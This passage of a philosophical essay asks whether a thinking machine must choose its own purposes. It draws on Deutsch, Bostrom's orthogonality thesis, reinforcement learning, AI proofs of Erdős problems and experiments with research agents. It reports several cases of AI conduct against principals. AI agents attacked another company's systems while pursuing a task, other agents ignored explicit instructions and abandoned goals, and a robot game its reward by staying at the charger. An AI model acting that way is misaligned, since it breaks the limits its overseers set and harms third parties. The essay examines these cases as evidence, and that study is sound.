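Most of Deutsch's essay fits the reading that thinking comes in degrees. He says that the more a person's creativity "is forced into a monomaniacal channel", the worse that person gets at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He also calls prehistoric people "barely people", which suggests a scale. On this reading, the AGI that can't stop playing chess would be a damaged thinker, and the wrong done to it would be the damage. This view is coherent and may well be true, but it is about what makes thinking go well, so it allows that a being unable to choose its own purposes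 can still think.

### A reward function and a warehouse robot

The "reward" in Deutsch's title refers partly to reinforcement learning, a common way of training programs. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the program a number after each thing it does. A policy is a rule that fixes what the program does in each situation. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

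J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

r₁ is the reward after the first step, T is the number of steps, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes when the program follows π. Many versions also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each box it carries, and each trip takes a minute. Its battery is low, so after each trip it has an even chance of going dead for the rest of the shift. Recharging takes a minute, earns nothing, and removes that risk until the shift ends. With four minutes left, a robot that keeps carrying boxes will earn an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 points, while one that recharges immediately will earn 3.

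| Minutes left | Expected points if it keeps carrying | Points if it recharges immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.875 | **3** |
| 3 | 1.75 | **2** |
| 2 | **1.5** | 1 |

The best policy is therefore to recharge if at least three minutes are left and otherwise to keep carrying. Carrying for a while and recharging later never does better. The designer doesn't need to work this out. She can start the robot with random behaviour, run thousands of simulated shifts, and have the training procedure make the actions that preceded high totals more likely. The reward function has no term for batteries, but the robot ends up recharging at sensible times. If she instead awarded points for minutes spent at the charger, the same procedure would produce a robot that never left it.

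Like the clerk's complete scoring rule, the reward function defines success but does not specify how to achieve it. This robot could do its job with a table of three entries, so it is no better a candidate for a mind than the torpedo. But the structure is the same for tasks that require long chains of planning. The mathematics does not require the program to have any say in choosing the reward function.

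### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) generalized this independence in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis. He argued that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. A machine far more intelligent than any human might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or of calculating the digits of pi for ever.

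Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This lets him avoid arguing about whether strange goals are irrational. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example when scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

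The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is not too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

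Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this must hold that even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal in question. He allows that the motivation might be a threat. But people who counted sand under threat would be in the accountant's position, because they would be doing it to stay alive. Their success would show that people can pursue almost any goal skilfully, which is a weaker claim than that something could exist with that goal as its only final end.

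If Bostrom is right and this sort of intelligence involves thinking, something could think very well about how to achieve a goal that its makers chose. This would count against the exercise version. It wouldn't necessarily count against the capacity version, because Bostrom's agents may be able to change their goals but choose not to. An agent that wants sand counted has a reason to keep that goal, because the sand is more likely to get counted if it does. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its goals. If others could inspect an agent's goals and would deal only with agents that valued keeping promises for its own sake, the agent might give itself that goal. It would have chosen a final goal only because having it served its other goals, without asking whether promises are worth keeping.

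Deutsch's remark about monomania is an explicit objection to Bostrom. If forcing a mind to think along one line makes it bad at solving unexpected problems, then a brilliant machine with a single trivial goal is not a real possibility. His evidence is what oppression did to prehistoric people. But those people had curiosity and other wishes for their elders to suppress, while a machine built to count sand might have none. It could consider any idea, including that counting sand is pointless, and evaluate whether that idea would help it count. Deutsch's objection applies to restricting which ideas a mind can consider, but it isn't clear that it applies to fixing a mind's final goal. It does suggest the prediction that programs with fixed goals should do badly at problems that need new ideas.

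### New mathematics on assigned questions

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its programs had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, programs have had their greatest mathematical successes on questions Erdős posed.

Companies tend to announce successes but not failures, so it was hard to tell how often this happens. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to find out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five programs got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help. They had to write a proof or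 disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI program, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four programs solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra brought its total to five in further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets, at a cost of over $220,000. Others then worked on the problems too, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved as of 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The list would also include any problems that people solved unaided.

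One of Astra's five solutions concerns a question Erdős asked in 1931, when he was 18. He wanted to know how small the largest number in a set of whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is only 7. A set of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ possible selections, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is a half for 1, 2, 4 and 8 and seven sixteenths for 3, 5, 6 and 7, and mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to about 22 per cent. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as close to zero as one likes.

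Astra's result is hard to reconcile with Lovelace's view that a machine could not anticipate a truth nobody had worked out. It is also evidence against the prediction that fixed goals prevent new ideas, because Astra could not choose its question and the Lean checker fixed in advance exactly what would count as an answer.

Deutsch had half conceded the point before any of this happened. In *The Deutsch Files I*, he told the investor Naval that ChatGPT had no understanding at all, and that he would be wrong if such programs proved the Riemann conjecture, a famous open problem about prime numbers. He doubted that they would prove that "or anything like it". None of the 68 problems is as famous as Riemann's. But a program that proved the Riemann conjecture would be answering a question that somebody else had asked, so in that conversation Deutsch didn't insist that it choose its own problem.

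It is harder to say how much new thinking the proofs contain. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method may solve an old problem, and that experts can need time to tell a significant idea from repackaging. Astra also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It doesn't seem to have reproduced a single stored answer, because its six disproofs of one conjecture appear to contain three different arguments. But a proof can be correct without making clear why the result is true. To understand the argument about Erdős's 1931 question, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Deutsch could say that the explanation began with Bloom, though that seems to give a little too little credit to whatever found the construction.

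Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, is often much harder than proving them. This makes asking and answering harder to separate, because someone who is assigned a theorem usually still has to decide which smaller questions are worth asking in order to prove it, just as the doctor had to think of the pipes.

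### Research that people direct

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents, which are programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

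The company says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue (Fortune, 2026). Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

These are the company's own figures, and they describe how it divides work between its staff and the agents. A firm may keep decisions for its staff because the agents would decide badly, because it doesn't trust them, or because deciding takes few words compared with writing code. The amount a manager or an agent writes doesn't measure the ability to plan.

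In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people hand over more of the work. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's program Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 for its running costs and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

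The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. When automatic reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. They left over half of their budget unspent and ignored explicit instructions on paper length. A second run on one of the questions, with a different program, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

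The agents could do what somebody had specified but couldn't tell what was worth doing. A defender of the necessity thesis could take this as support and say that a mind without purposes of its own would have the same limitation. The argument has some merit, because "a paper worth publishing" is a vague goal, like "a good, cheap hotel", and much of the work is deciding what would count as one.

But the experiment didn't vary how much freedom the agents had to choose their purposes, so it can't show that a lack of freedom caused the failures. Inexperience would explain them just as well. A first-year student might also abandon a good idea after one bad test, and we would still say that he can think. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two questions, used programs older than Astra, and had reviewers who knew that a program had written the papers. Their results are good evidence of what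 those agents could do that summer. The agents ignored some instructions, but this is weak evidence of independence, because an agent can forget a page limit without rejecting it.

### Programs without a task

People usually give a program its purpose, but in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) examined what language models do without one. He ran six models three times each and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the software immediately restarted it with that note. The model could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

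Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the model set up a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, invented a search method in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four mistakes in its own code. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini model wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

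These models did something that looks like choosing a purpose. Nobody had mentioned ants to o3, for example. Every run with GPT-5 or o3 produced projects, and every run with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not genuine self-awareness. The experimenters had set most of the models to give nearly the same output each time, which may explain part of the consistency, although Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each of its three runs. A consistent pattern doesn't prove that a model wasn't choosing, because people can also choose the same activity every time.

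A more serious difficulty is that the models did have instructions. The same text told them that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. A model that picked ants was therefore specifying an end that Szeider had supplied, much as someone who wants an interesting holiday might decide to walk along Hadrian's Wall. The models also needed a push from outside, like the patients who played bridge only when somebody got them going, and the software gave them one ten times by restarting them after every cycle. The experiment shows that a language model can fill in a very vague purpose, but not whether it would have a purpose if nobody asked it to.

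### Whether goals from training are a program's own

A language model's instructions are only one source of its goals. Training also gives it tendencies that affect how it does every task, and it isn't obvious whether these are the model's own or imposed on it.

It may be a mistake to ask whether a program's goals are its own or were given to it by people, because a goal can be both, like the wish to fetch in Petersen's Labradors. Helpfulness could therefore be a program's own goal even if people trained it to be helpful, though the training is no reason to think so.

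Training is also a less direct way of giving something a goal than people often suppose. If the boxes lay under a red lamp in every simulated shift, the warehouse robot may have learned to drive to the lamp. If somebody then moves the lamp to an empty corner, the robot will go there and wait. Its designer rewarded it for carrying boxes, and nobody wanted it to visit lamps, so the tendency isn't a derived purpose in the ordinary sense. But a goal that nobody intended isn't necessarily the machine's own. A torpedo that steers to a noisemaker is also doing what nobody wanted, and few people would say that noise is the torpedo's own goal.

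People who build large models have a similar practical worry. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI "is grown more than designed". He distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it has principles that carry over to unclear or unfamiliar situations. He mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had been taught elsewhere. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue objectives of their own.

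Deutsch looks for disobedience as a mark of thinking, but an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task is still pursuing the goal it was given. Wiener's bottle factory likewise ruined its owner by doing exactly what he had programmed it to do. An agent would give better evidence of choosing its own purposes if it understood its task, could do it, and gave a reason for thinking the task not worth doing. Even that would be hard to interpret, because human writing contains many explanations of why people don't want to do things, and an agent trained on it could be imitating them.

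Two recent papers disagree about whether it matters that a program's goals come from outside. In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), which reappeared in 2026, Rehak denies that AI systems have agency. He says agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers have built in. He concludes that they are tools and worries that calling them agents distracts attention from the companies that use them.

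That worry is reasonable, but the argument from origins would also rule out Beth, who is an agent when she sits down to write a paper even though her love of philosophy came from the dean's team. Determinism doesn't support the worry either, for the reason given in the discussion of the accountant and the criminal. Deutsch, who wants far more independence from a thinking program than anybody else discussed here, says that it makes no difference whether the program is deterministic. Rehak's other requirements are a stronger objection. If current systems really have no internal representation of their situation, they aren't agents, wherever their goals came from. Rehak asserts that they have no such representation more than he argues for it, and somebody would have to examine the systems to check.

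Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, holds that an agent is autonomous if nobody has a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation to act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. A program that writes code for a customer is a delegated agent, while one that plays games against itself is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside. Somebody may still own that program and be able to switch it off, but Ferreira treats this as a separate matter.

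This is a useful way to decide who must answer for what a program does, but it has little to do with autonomy of purpose. The game-playing program may be no more able to question winning than the chess programs Deutsch describes. And if a customer revoked her mandate over an agent, it could become autonomous without any change in how it worked. Similarly, a slave whose master dies without heirs may gain a new legal position, but he could already think before then.

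In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose the means to goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and values. This distinction is closer to the one the necessity thesis requires. Yamada says that many current systems have only weak autonomy. He sets aside whether such systems think or are conscious, on the grounds that others can observe only their behavior.

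### Proofs and provers

An engineer can sensibly set that question aside, but the necessity thesis is about thought. If Astra thinks and has only the weak kind of autonomy, the capacity version is false. If it doesn't think, its results, however impressive, are not evidence against any version of the thesis.

Astra's performance doesn't settle whether it thinks. The Peacocke marionette behaved like a person because somebody had compiled a list of responses, and the objection to it was about how it produced its behaviour. Astra is certainly not following such a list, since nobody could have listed a proof that nobody knew. That removes one reason for denying that it thinks, but it doesn't establish that Astra believes or understands anything, still less that it has experiences. People who disagree about this can agree about every result in the Epoch test.

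Failure doesn't settle whether a program thinks either. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers may have had minds but been bad at research. It would be more useful to know how a program reaches its answers, including whether it keeps track of what it has established and whether changing one step changes what follows, as Demetriou's argument about Professor Plum would suggest. The Lean checker can't show this because it accepts any correct proof, even one typed at random.
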